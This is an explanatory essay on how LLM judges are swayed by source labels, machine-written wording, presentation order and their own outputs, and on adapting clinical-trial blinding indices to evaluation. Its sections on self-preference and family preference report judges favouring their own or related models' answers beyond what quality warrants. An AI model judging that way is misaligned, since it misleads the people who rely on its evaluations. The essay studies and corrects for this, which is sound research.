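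When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility. A general preference for that label would have raised all three scores, so the judges seem to associate each source with particular strengths and weaknesses.

To test these explanations separately, researchers could give the same label-swapped pairs to one model at successive stages of training and see when the bias appears. If it is already present before preference training, the model probably learned it from ordinary text, and if it appears or grows afterwards, preference training has contributed. Sun and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen3-30B models can't show this, because the version they call the base model had already been through post-training.

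In a stronger test, researchers would train one copy of a small model on the usual text and another on text without negative remarks about AI writing, then compare how much each copy's judgments shift when the labels are swapped. An evaluator could also test whether a judge uses labels as evidence by telling it that a coin toss decided which text got which label. A judge that was drawing sensible inferences from the labels should then stop responding to them.

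## Do LLM judges favour machine-written answers when no source is given?

In several experiments, LLM judges chose machine-written text more often than people did, even though the prompt did not name a source. The gap was over 50 percentage points for one set of product descriptions, about zero for one set of film summaries, and slightly negative for Queneau's exercises. Bias in the judge is one possible explanation for a large gap, but there are others.

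Suppose an LLM judge picks the model's answer in 80% of pairs and people pick it in 60% of the same pairs. If the model's answers deserve to win 60% of the time, the judge is biased by 20 points. If they deserve to win 80%, the judge is right, and people are undervaluing the model's answers, perhaps because they dislike the style or miss errors in the human ones. If they deserve 70%, both are off by 10 points. In general,

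judge's share − people's share = judge's bias − people's bias

The quality of the answers cancels out, so the gap alone can't show whose bias is responsible.

### Evidence that can separate bias from quality

The best evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and short programs. An evaluator can establish which answer is right without relying on opinion, then see whether the judge prefers it. Most comparisons between human-written and machine-written answers involve advice, summaries or stories, which can't be checked this way.

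For those tasks, the next best comparison is with the preferences of skilled human judges on the same pairs. Experts who agree closely with one another are more convincing than a few lay readers, but their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either, since they can also react to a source they recognise.

An evaluator can also have a model reword a human text while keeping its content, so that any change in the verdict must come from the wording. Such a change isn't always bias, because the new wording may be clearer. But if the judge is deciding whether a passage answers a question, wording should hardly matter, and a large shift would be hard to justify.

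### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour things that a model has described. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote new descriptions and then chose between the human and machine versions.

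The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy, rather than which text was better written. Both texts in a pair described the same thing, so a careful buyer would have little reason to favour either.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each text. The machine-written texts they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

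| Items | Machine text by | People chose it | Models chose it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

Laurito and colleagues treat the gap between the models' preferences and people's as bias, because they take people's preferences as a plausible upper limit on what real quality could explain. This argument is strongest for the products, where people clearly preferred the sellers' descriptions and the models clearly preferred the machine-written ones.

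The three kinds of item also differ in how well the researchers held content fixed. For products, GPT-4 first turned the seller's description into a bare list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models received everything except the abstract and were told to match the original abstract's length, because otherwise their abstracts ran two to three times as long. For films, they received only the title and year. A model writing from memory may include different events from those in the human summary, so the film results mix differences in content with differences in style.

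### Recounting the human choices

The human assistants could answer that they had no preference, and how those answers are counted affects the gap between people and models. The 2024 preprint, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI AI Bias*, gives the counts for products and papers. In the comparisons with GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people chose the machine's text 94 times and the human's 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The preprint reports a ratio of 0.29, which is 94 divided by all 321 answers, but it calculates the models' shares after dropping answers with no clear choice. Dropping people's undecided answers too raises their share to 34% (94 out of 279).

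The same correction for all four sets, beside the average of the preprint's eight LLM judges, gives:

| Items and writer | People, as reported | People, undecided answers dropped | Eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 34% | 61% or 67%, depending on the writing prompt |
| Products, GPT-4 | 28% | 30% | 83% |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 60% | 65% | 73% |

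The gap for products remains very large. The gaps for abstracts shrink to about 5 and 8 points. The margins of error on the human shares are about 7 and 6 points if every choice is treated as independent, and they should be wider because so few people made the choices. The main text of the 2025 article gives percentages without counts, and some differ from the preprint's, so the correction can't be applied exactly to the published figures. If the published shares also count undecided answers against the model, the published gaps are a few points too large.

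### What order does to the result

LLM judges often favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 chose the first product description 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with film summaries. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which stops this habit from helping either side but pulls the result towards 50%. A judge that always picked the first text would score exactly 50% whatever it thought of the writing. If *s* is the share of pairs that order decides, and *c* is the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge chooses the machine's text,

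observed share = *s* × 50% + (1 − *s*) × *c*

Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the study's public data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Across the 27 runs that recorded the models' first-position choices, the share of pairs decided by order (*s*) ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. When Llama 3.1 judged its own product descriptions, order decided 72% of the pairs. It chose the machine's text in 63% of all pairs, which implies that it did so in about 96% of those not decided by order. Order effects therefore probably hide part of the models' preference.

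Individual results are also unstable. In two runs of the same test on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% and 49% of the time.

### When experts judge the same kind of draft

Thirteen research assistants are a thin basis for deciding what good writing is. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, had 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers compare unlabelled literature reviews on topics they knew. Against human drafts, AI systems won 208 of the 904 comparisons that had a winner, or 23%. The researchers then had an LLM judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, compare the drafts in 500 sampled pairs. These are the rankings for overall usefulness that follow from the two sets of verdicts:

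| Draft written by | Experts' rank | LLM judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |

The judge and the experts ranked the nine AI systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Including the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64 (the paper reports 0.467, which does not match its printed rankings). So a general inability to evaluate literature reviews doesn't explain why the judge differed so much from the experts on the human drafts.

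The experts agreed on overall usefulness about 86% of the time, so their preference for human drafts is less likely to have been individual taste. They could still have shared a bias against drafts they thought a chatbot had written, but that bias would have to be very large to explain a fall from first place to eighth.

A second LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen3 about 75% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this agreement to a shared preference for fluent, polished text, which is plausible, but they did not test it by rewriting the drafts. The agreement also means that an evaluator can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

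LLM judges don't always favour machine text, however. In Haverals and Martin's study, 13 models judging unlabelled texts chose GPT-4's imitations of Queneau about half the time, less often than people did. Queneau's original is a published classic that the models may have seen in training, whereas they are less likely to have seen a seller's product description or a researcher's draft.

### Paper sections judged in both orders

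Newer and stronger judges show a similar preference, though there are no human verdicts to compare it with. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), researchers at Meta and several universities removed 52 sections (abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions) from 13 computer science papers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote replacements of about the same length. Both models then judged whether the original or the replacement was better for the paper. They saw each pair in both orders, and a version won only if the judge chose it both times.

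The machine's version won in 33 to 44 of the 52 sections (63.5% to 84.6%), depending on the writer and judge. With a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that GPT-5.6 helped design, the machine's version scored higher in every case.

Li and colleagues call this a failure because they assume the human sections are better. The assumption is reasonable but untested. They report no human verdicts on these pairs, and they chose the 13 papers by having another model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, rate 400 papers for writing quality. Skilled researchers can write mediocre abstracts, so some of the machine-written sections that won may be better than the human ones.

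The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise the rubric-writing instructions to widen the gap in favour of the human text. The resulting rubrics scored the human sections higher, even for papers not used in the revision. The instructions were revised to produce this result, so the reversal doesn't show that the human sections were better. The change in the rubrics is more informative. The first rubrics listed claims and results that a section should convey, which rewarded sections that retold the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded leaving out material that belonged elsewhere.

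A little evidence suggests that people value this restraint. The researchers trained a smaller model with the revised rubrics. In a blind comparison using their own papers, they preferred the sections it wrote after training to those it wrote before, 16 to 2. But both versions were machine-written, and the researchers were judging a method they had designed.

### Word overlap with human summaries

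Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked whether judges' preference for machine text depends on how much it differs from the human text. Nine small models, most with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, compared human and machine summaries of news and how-to articles. The human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and the machine summaries had a target of 100. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

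Overlap was measured with ROUGE and BLEU, two families of scores based on how many words and short phrases two texts share. All the judges except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, chose the machine's summary more often as overlap fell. The human summary rarely won at any level of overlap.

Part of the first result is almost inevitable. If two summaries share nearly all their wording, the judge's choice will depend mostly on their order, so ties will increase. The preference for the machine's summary therefore has to weaken as the texts converge, whether it comes from bias or from good reasons.

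The rarity of human wins is harder to dismiss, but it too could reflect the quality of the summaries. One of the two collections is CNN/DailyMail, whose human-written summaries had already proved a weak standard in Stiennon and colleagues' tests. Fang and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so their experiment can't show whether the judges overrated the machine's summaries or correctly rejected poor human ones.

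### Rewriting the same passage

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no preference for machine wording when they held content fixed. They took 4,000 pairs of a search query and a human-written passage, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reword each passage, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade the relevance of both versions to the query. The reworded passages received slightly more low grades than the originals, whereas a judge that favoured machine prose should have graded them higher.

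This is good evidence that one judge did not reward machine wording when grading relevance, even though the rewriter came from the same family as the judge. It is weaker evidence about how judges choose the better of two answers, because relevance depends mainly on what a passage is about and the judge graded passages one at a time.

In the same experiments, Balog and colleagues also built a "perfect" ranking by sorting passages by the relevance grades human assessors had given them. For one set of queries, this ranking scored 0.892 out of 1 by the human grades, and the best ranking by a language model scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the language model's ranking scored higher, at 0.947 compared with 0.864 for the "perfect" ranking.

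The paper calls this a bias towards LLM-based rankers. All the rankings used the same human-written passages, so the bias can't be a preference for machine prose. The comparison also favours the human grades, because the "perfect" ranking was built from them and was bound to score well by them. But the result shows how a judge can favour a machine without responding to style. If the judge and the ranker make the same mistakes about relevance, the judge will mark those mistakes as correct.

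### Do judges favour their own model's answers?

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. *G-Eval* (2023), by Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues, reported an early sign of it when using GPT-4 to score summaries. GPT-4 gave higher scores to summaries by its predecessor, GPT-3.5, than to those by freelance writers, even when people had preferred the writers' summaries. The researchers suggested that a model may use the same criteria to write summaries and to judge them.

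In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues proposed self-recognition as a cause, meaning that a judge recognises its own work and then favours it. They trained models to identify their own summaries more accurately, and the models' preference for those summaries rose along with their accuracy. However, two later studies that Żatuchin cites, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) and *Know Thyself?* (2025), found no consistent self-recognition across the models they tested.

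Familiarity is a simpler explanation, because it doesn't require the judge to identify the writer. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to a model. The model reads the text token by token and gives each actual token a probability *p*, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, with lower values meaning more predictable. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. A model tends to write tokens it considers probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Koki Wataoka and colleagues reported in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that LLM judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than people did, whoever had written it.

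Self-recognition should make a judge favour only its own answers, while familiarity should make it favour any text it finds predictable, including the output of other models trained on similar data and perhaps famous human texts. Perplexity does not measure bias alone, though, because people often like clear, conventional writing, which is also predictable.

Żatuchin tested the first prediction with Laurito and colleagues' data, which paired five writers with five judges. In five of the 25 combinations, a model judged its own text. For products, judges chose the machine's text 78.8% of the time in those five combinations and 77.5% in the other 20. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (plausible range −0.8 to 4.6). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true advantage of 5 points, so self-preference in this experiment was small or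 absent. All five judges favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether one style of text appeals to all models. Anyone can recompute the figures from public data, but they cover only five models, none newer than 2024, and only one pair from the same company.

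### Self-preference after allowing for quality

A judge may also choose its own answers because they are right. Suppose a judge compares its answers with another model's on 200 questions where exactly one of the two is correct. Its own answer is correct 150 times, and it chooses its own answer 170 times. A judge that always chose the correct answer would choose its own 75% of the time. This judge does so 85% of the time, and only the 10-point difference suggests favouritism.

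Even the extra 10 points may not be self-preference. Suppose the judge chose its own wrong answer on 30 of the 50 questions it had failed. It finds those questions hard, so it might have accepted the same mistake from anyone. If it accepts another model's wrong answers on 25 of 50 such questions, only five of its choices suggest a preference for its own work.

Research that makes corrections like these, as Żatuchin summarises it, has found smaller effects than the early work did:

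| Work | How it allowed for quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) | Tasks with checkable answers | Most self-preference by strong judges was warranted |
| *Beyond the Surface* (2025) | Reference verdicts, then both answers rewritten in one style | Rewriting cut self-preference by a third to a half |
| *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) | Comparison with the judge's usual voting pattern | About half of the reported cases survived |
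| *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) | Pairs of equal quality, 20 judges | Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down |

The rewriting result suggests that style accounts for much of self-preference, but not all of it. The rest could come from content, for example when a judge favours an answer because its claims match those the judge would have generated.

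Judges may also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that answers from the judge's model family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points, with judges' verdicts on their own outputs excluded. In LitReview Arena, where the judge was a Qwen model, the only two disagreements about the order of the AI systems each moved a Qwen system up one place past a rival. Two such swaps could easily be chance, but both are consistent with a judge favouring its own family.

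When LLM judges compare machine-written answers with human ones, a shared preference for machine-written text is a bigger problem than a judge's preference for its own output. For example, replacing GPT-5 as GDPval's automated grader might remove an advantage for GPT-5's own deliverables, but not a general preference for machine-written work over the professionals' work.

### How a judge can favour machine text and human labels

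These findings seem to conflict with the label experiments, in which LLM judges usually favoured whatever carried a human label. But the text and the label can affect a judge separately. With invented scores out of 10:

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Machine-written text | 7.8 | 7.2 |

Sun and colleagues found that their LLM judges of health answers favoured machine-written text by 0.8 points and the human label by 0.6 points.

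When no label gives the source, a judge can respond to familiar wording without inferring who wrote it. If the judge inferred the source from the text and reacted as it does to an AI label, machine text would lose part of its advantage. In the experiments where machine text won easily, either the judges rarely inferred the source or the appeal of the text outweighed the effect of doing so.

With true labels, the machine's text leads by only 0.2 points in this example, 7.2 to 7.0. If the label effect were 0.8 points instead of 0.6, the two texts would tie, and the judge would appear neutral even though both the wording and the label strongly affected its scores. Without labels, the machine's text would lead by the full 0.8 points, and only evidence about the answers themselves could show how much of that lead reflects a better answer.

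## When should the source be hidden, and how can an evaluator correct for imperfect blinding?

A judge can have good reason to respond to a source label. The judge may learn something about the answer from the label that the text doesn't show, and some readers care about authorship itself. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the comparison should measure before treating a label effect as an error.

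### When a label is useful evidence

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol with a certain medicine and gets two answers that contradict each other. Both are equally convincing, and the patient can't check either. The patient thinks that one source is right 90% of the time and the other 80% of the time. If exactly one answer is right and the sources make their mistakes independently, the probability that the first source is right is

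(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%

The patient should choose the first answer, and the label is the only reason to do so. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, defend this kind of reasoning with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief given new evidence. They point out that medical advice from a doctor deserves different weight than the same advice from an anonymous blog.

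The same reasoning shows when the label should stop mattering. Suppose the first answer comes from a source that is right 90% of the time and the second from one that is right 80% of the time. Going by source alone, their odds of being right are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. The judge multiplies each answer's odds by the strength of the evidence in its text, meaning how much more likely a right answer is to read that way than a wrong one. The second answer comes out ahead only if the evidence in its text is more than 2.25 times (9/4) as strong as the evidence in the first. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous error in the first answer has much stronger evidence than that and can mostly ignore the label.

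Slight distrust can also produce a large label effect. A patient who reasons this way chooses the more trusted source whenever two answers are equally convincing, so swapping the labels would change each of those verdicts, even though the patient thinks the sources differ by only 10 points.

A label effect is much harder to defend when the judge can check the text. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, GPT-4's lipogram breaks the rule against the letter "e". The LLM judges chose it in 11 of 38 runs under its true label and in 23 of 36 when the label named Queneau as its author. One of them, GPT-4o Mini, praised it for leaving out the letter. The judges didn't need the label to tell which text kept the rule, because they could have counted the letters.

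Even a judge who reasons sensibly from a label needs accurate beliefs about the sources. A judge who assumes that physicians are right more often than chatbots may have formed that view years ago. If it is out of date, correct labels could lead the judge to choose the worse answer.

The best reason to hide the source when measuring quality is that judges may otherwise rely on what they already believe about language models. The win rate then partly reflects those beliefs instead of testing them. A hundred judges who share one outdated belief add no more evidence for it than one judge does. Hahn and colleagues accept that in some contexts an argument should "stand on its own", and a test of whether a model writes good answers is such a context. Anyone with reliable information about a source's track record can still take it into account after the test.

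### When readers care who wrote the text

For some kinds of writing, the author's identity is part of what readers value. Haverals and Martin describe a 1991 experiment in which people read metaphorical statements attributed either to a "famous 20th-century poet" or to "a computer program". Participants found the same statements more meaningful, and processed them faster, when they thought a poet had written them. In other research they cite, readers understood satire better when they knew what the author intended. Considering who wrote a satirical text isn't prejudice, because a paragraph praising a cruel policy means something different from a satirist than from a supporter of the policy.

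Some literary critics reject this view. Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" that the author should not govern how people read a text. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute. A reader who wants a poem about grief to come from someone who has grieved is judging the poem together with its origin. That is reasonable when choosing what to read, and it doesn't mean the reader has misjudged the wording.

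Considering the source is less reasonable when the evaluator has asked about something else. Haverals and Martin asked which text better captured a style, so a judge who chose a text because its author was human was answering a different question, even if the preference was sincere. The instructions therefore matter as much as the labels. Judges can reasonably consider authorship when asked which text they would rather read, but not when asked which one follows the brief better.

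### Which condition suits which purpose

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable condition |
|---|---|
| How good the text is | Blind |
| How people will receive the text when they know its source | Open-label |
| How much disclosure changes its reception | Blind and open-label, with the same texts |
| Whether judges respond to the label or to the text | Open-label and counterfactual |

Medical researchers face a similar choice. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, notes that blinding patients makes a trial of ordinary care less realistic, because patients normally know which treatment they are getting. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* likewise describes blinding as typical of trials that test a treatment in ideal conditions, and lists its drawbacks, including extra expense and more difficult recruitment.

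People who use a chatbot know that they are using one, so an open-label test better predicts how they will react, provided that its labels resemble what the product displays. Patients rarely see a pair of answers headed "Human" and "AI". If they will see one answer with a notice that AI wrote it, the evaluator should show judges one answer with the same notice. A company deciding whether to tell patients that AI drafted a message needs both blinded and open-label tests, because the decision depends on the difference between their results.

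### The blinding index

Removing the labels doesn't guarantee a blind test, since some judges may recognise the source from the text. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index to measure this problem in medicine, where patients guess whether they received the treatment or the control. Applied to judges who guess which of two answers a machine wrote, it is

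*B* = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every judge guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every judge guesses wrong. With 70 right and 30 wrong guesses, *B* is 0.4. It is also 0.4 with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 undecided, so a reader needs all three counts to interpret the index.

A negative index doesn't mean that the blinding worked. In the test of the medical system CaBot, physicians guessed the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, so *B* was −0.48 if all the other guesses were wrong. Their mistaken beliefs about the source could still have influenced their verdicts.

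Bang and colleagues' method gives a separate blinding index for each group of patients in a clinical trial. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) uses an acupuncture trial to show why both groups' indices are necessary. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, for an index of 1, which taken alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who received sham acupuncture also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Since nearly everyone believed the same thing, beliefs could hardly explain a difference between the groups.

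Judges who read one text at a time can produce the same pattern by calling everything human. In that case, the evaluator should calculate *B* separately for human and machine texts and add the two values, which gives 0.19 in the acupuncture trial. When judges see a human text paired with a machine text, one guess covers both, so one index is enough.

Blinding can effectively hide whether a person or a machine produced a piece of work. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also calculate the index for a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from AI or from a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. The two indices were 0.07 and 0.09, well within the informal limit of 0.2 that some researchers use. Unlike a page of advice, such an interpretation presumably contains little prose that could reveal its author.

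### A simple correction

The index can be combined with a measured label effect to estimate how far recognition has distorted a win rate. Let δ be the number of percentage points by which true labels lower the model's win rate, and suppose that swapped labels raise it by the same amount. If a guess affects a judge exactly as a label would, each right guess lowers the model's expected win rate by δ and each wrong guess raises it by δ. Undecided judges don't move it. Averaging over all the judges gives

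observed win rate = fully blind win rate − δ × *B*

The fully blind win rate is the rate that the same judges would produce if they had no idea who wrote each answer. To estimate it, the evaluator adds δ × *B* to the observed win rate. This estimate accounts for judges who mistake the model's answer for a person's as well as those who recognise it, whereas the earlier expression for a blind win rate, *q* + *r* × *d*, accounted only for the latter.

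For people, Haverals and Martin found a difference of 13.7 points between true and swapped labels, so δ is half of that, or 6.85. If 70% of judges guess right and 30% guess wrong, *B* is 0.4 and the distortion is 2.7 points. For their LLM judges the difference was 34.3 points, which makes δ 17.15 and the distortion 6.9 points. The distortion grows in proportion to *B*:

| Blinding index | Distortion with people's δ (6.85) | Distortion with LLM judges' δ (17.15) |
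|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.4 | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.8 | 5.5 points | 13.7 points |

With human judges and an index of 0.4, the correction would raise an observed win rate of 48% to 50.7%, enough to change which side is ahead. It would raise an observed win rate of 75% to 77.7%, which hardly matters.

These figures are only an illustration, because the values of δ come from a single literary task with labels that named Queneau, and the guesses are invented. They don't justify adding 2.7 points to the result of a medical or legal comparison. The index is also imprecise in a small test. With one guess from each of 50 judges, an index of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.25, so the distortion could be from 1.0 to 4.5 points even if δ were known exactly.

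### What the correction assumes

One assumption is that a guess affects a judge as much as a label does. A judge who is 60% sure that a machine wrote an answer should react less strongly than one who has been told so. If the reaction is proportional to how far the judge's confidence exceeds 50%, a judge who thinks the guess has probability *p* of being right shows 2*p* − 1 of the full label effect, or a fifth of it at 60%. With an average confidence of 75%, the 2.7-point distortion would halve to about 1.4 points.

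This assumption is particularly doubtful for LLM judges. They often favour machine-written text when the source is hidden, so they may not be inferring the source, or may not react to a guess about it as they do to a label. The 6.9 points could therefore be much too high.

The formula also assumes that labels have equally strong effects in both directions. That was nearly true of people, whose shifts were 7.5 and 6.2 points, but less so of LLM judges, whose shifts were 19.6 and 14.7. An evaluator who has measured the shifts in both directions can use them separately:

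distortion = (share right × drop under true labels) − (share wrong × rise under swapped labels)

With 70% right and 30% wrong, this gives 3.4 points for people and 9.3 for LLM judges, compared with 2.7 and 6.9 from the simpler formula.

The assumption most likely to fail is that guesses don't depend on how good an answer seems. Some judges might be unable to recognise machine prose, have nothing against it, and assume that the worse answer is the machine's. If the model wins 30% of comparisons, these judges will guess the source correctly only in the 70% that it loses, so *B* will be 0.4. The formula then adds 2.7 points to a win rate that needs no correction.

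In general, if guesses merely follow verdicts in this way and the model's win rate is *m*, then

*B* = 1 − 2*m*

If judges can't recognize the source and assume the better answer is the human's, the index is 0 when the two sides are equally good, −0.4 when the model wins 70% of the time, and 0.4 when it loses 70% of the time. An index of 0.4 is therefore better evidence of recognition when the sides are equally good than when the model mostly loses. Judges who are impressed by AI might instead credit the better answer to the machine, which reverses the sign.

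Participants in a blinded medical trial can base their guesses about treatment on their results. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, studied women who had received either a small scratch to the lining of the womb, which some doctors hoped would help them conceive, or a sham procedure. Some of the women guessed their treatment only after they knew whether they were pregnant. All nine who had conceived after the real procedure guessed correctly. In the sham group, five of the eight who had conceived guessed that they had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of the 62 who had not conceived. The trials found no evidence that the procedure helped, so the women were apparently inferring their treatment from an outcome it had not caused.

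Readers make similar inferences about an author from a text. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave people either expected claims, such as that drinking plenty is a good remedy for a severe cough, or unexpected ones, such as that Valium is. People trusted a source less after an unexpected claim and more after an expected one. A judge who thinks machines make strange mistakes may likewise take a strange mistake as a sign that a machine wrote the answer.

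### Asking for the guess

Despite these problems, most evaluators have little reason not to ask judges to guess the source. A guess takes seconds, while a careful comparison of professional work can take over an hour. Medical researchers rarely ask for such guesses, however. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites a review of 1,599 blinded trials, of which only 31 (2%) reported testing whether the blinding had worked.

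Researchers disagree about whether tests of blinding should be compulsory. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) argues that every blinded trial should assess and report the success of its blinding. CONSORT 2025 doesn't require a test, because a patient's guess may reflect a hunch about whether the treatment worked, but it calls for full reporting of any test that researchers do run. The same objection applies to comparisons of answers, since judges form a view of quality before they guess the source. Their guesses therefore need cautious interpretation, but this is a weak reason not to collect them, because without them readers can't tell how many judges had suspicions about the source.

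Judges should guess the source after giving their verdict, since asking earlier makes them think about authorship while they choose. Even then, judges who are asked after their first pair will expect the question after the second. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting all the verdicts first and then showing some of the pairs again for the guesses. Alternatively, a separate group of similar people can guess the sources without choosing a winner. Their guesses can't follow from their own verdicts, though they may still depend on how good each answer seems. This requires a second panel, whose members may have different skills from the first.

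The index also depends on whether people can answer "don't know". *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* reports on 26 patients in a surgical trial who had that option when asked which operation they had received. When the researchers replaced the "don't know" responses with forced guesses, the index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With only 13 patients in each group, a few guesses can cause such changes. But the result also shows that people who answer "don't know" can still have a suspicion, so it is sensible to offer that answer first and then ask undecided judges for their best guess. Asking how confident they are, and why, helps to distinguish recognition of the source from a general dislike of the answer.

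### Control conditions

With a swapped-label condition, the evaluator can measure δ using the same task and judges instead of taking it from another experiment. If label effects are symmetric, averaging the open-label and swapped-label results also gives a second estimate of the fully blind win rate, and this estimate doesn't depend on the judges' guesses about the source.

For the people in Haverals and Martin's experiment, that average is 54.7%, close to the observed blind result of 55.3%. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to have lowered the blind win rate much. But the comparison's margin of error is about 4 points, so it can't rule out a distortion as large as the 2.7 points in the worked example.

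Such precision is expensive. Haverals and Martin collected about 930 verdicts in each condition, mostly on very short texts. At GDPval's minimum rate of $40 for an hour-long comparison, one extra condition of that size would cost about $37,000. Swapping labels also deceives the judges, who need an explanation afterwards, and an expert who notices may stop believing any of the labels.

An evaluator can mix human–human control pairs, in which people wrote both answers, with the ordinary pairs and ask judges which answer, if either, a machine wrote. The share of human answers in the control pairs that judges attribute to a machine shows how readily they suspect AI. The control pairs also stop judges from assuming that every pair contains one answer of each kind, which would let them identify an answer as human just because the other looked artificial.

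In a labelled test, the evaluator can include control pairs of two human answers and give the AI label to one of them at random. Any consistent disadvantage for the answers with that label is then a label effect, because humans wrote both answers in each pair. However, each control pair needs a second human answer and uses up a verdict that doesn't measure the model's quality.

### Making the answers look alike

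Drug trials achieve blinding by making the treatments look the same. One trial cited in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* matched its placebo to the drug in taste, colour and size. This doesn't interfere with the test, because researchers usually aren't testing a tablet's colour. But an answer's structure and wording are part of what the reader gets, so making two answers look the same can change what the judges are comparing.

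Some changes carry little risk, such as using one typeface, removing file metadata and deleting a model's references to its own name. Whether other changes are suitable depends on the question being studied. For example, testing answers in a plain template is realistic if a hospital would paste all advice into that template, but not if patients would see the model's headings and lists. Where the choice is unclear, the evaluator can show the original answers to some judges and the normalised versions to others. If both the win rate and the blinding index differ between the two groups, that would suggest that format helps judges recognise the source, but it wouldn't show how much of the difference in win rate comes from recognition.

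Presentation order is easier to deal with. People should see each pair in a random order, and an LLM judge should see it in both orders. Using both orders doubles the number of judgments, and the evaluator needs a rule for verdicts that change with the order. Counting them as ties is reasonable, as long as the report gives their number separately from the ties that judges declared.

### Allowing for repeated verdicts

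Several verdicts from one judge are worth less than the same number from different judges, because each person has settled tastes. If the correlation between one person's verdicts is ρ and each person gives *n* of them, the variance of the win rate increases by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ

With five verdicts per judge, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment, and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The 3.2-point margin of error they report for the blind condition would become 3.8. For a panel of ten experts who each give 100 verdicts, the factor is 10.9, and the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 92 independent ones.

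A regression can estimate the effects of labels and order together while allowing for this dependence. If *P* is the probability that the model's answer wins,

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × label + *c* × order

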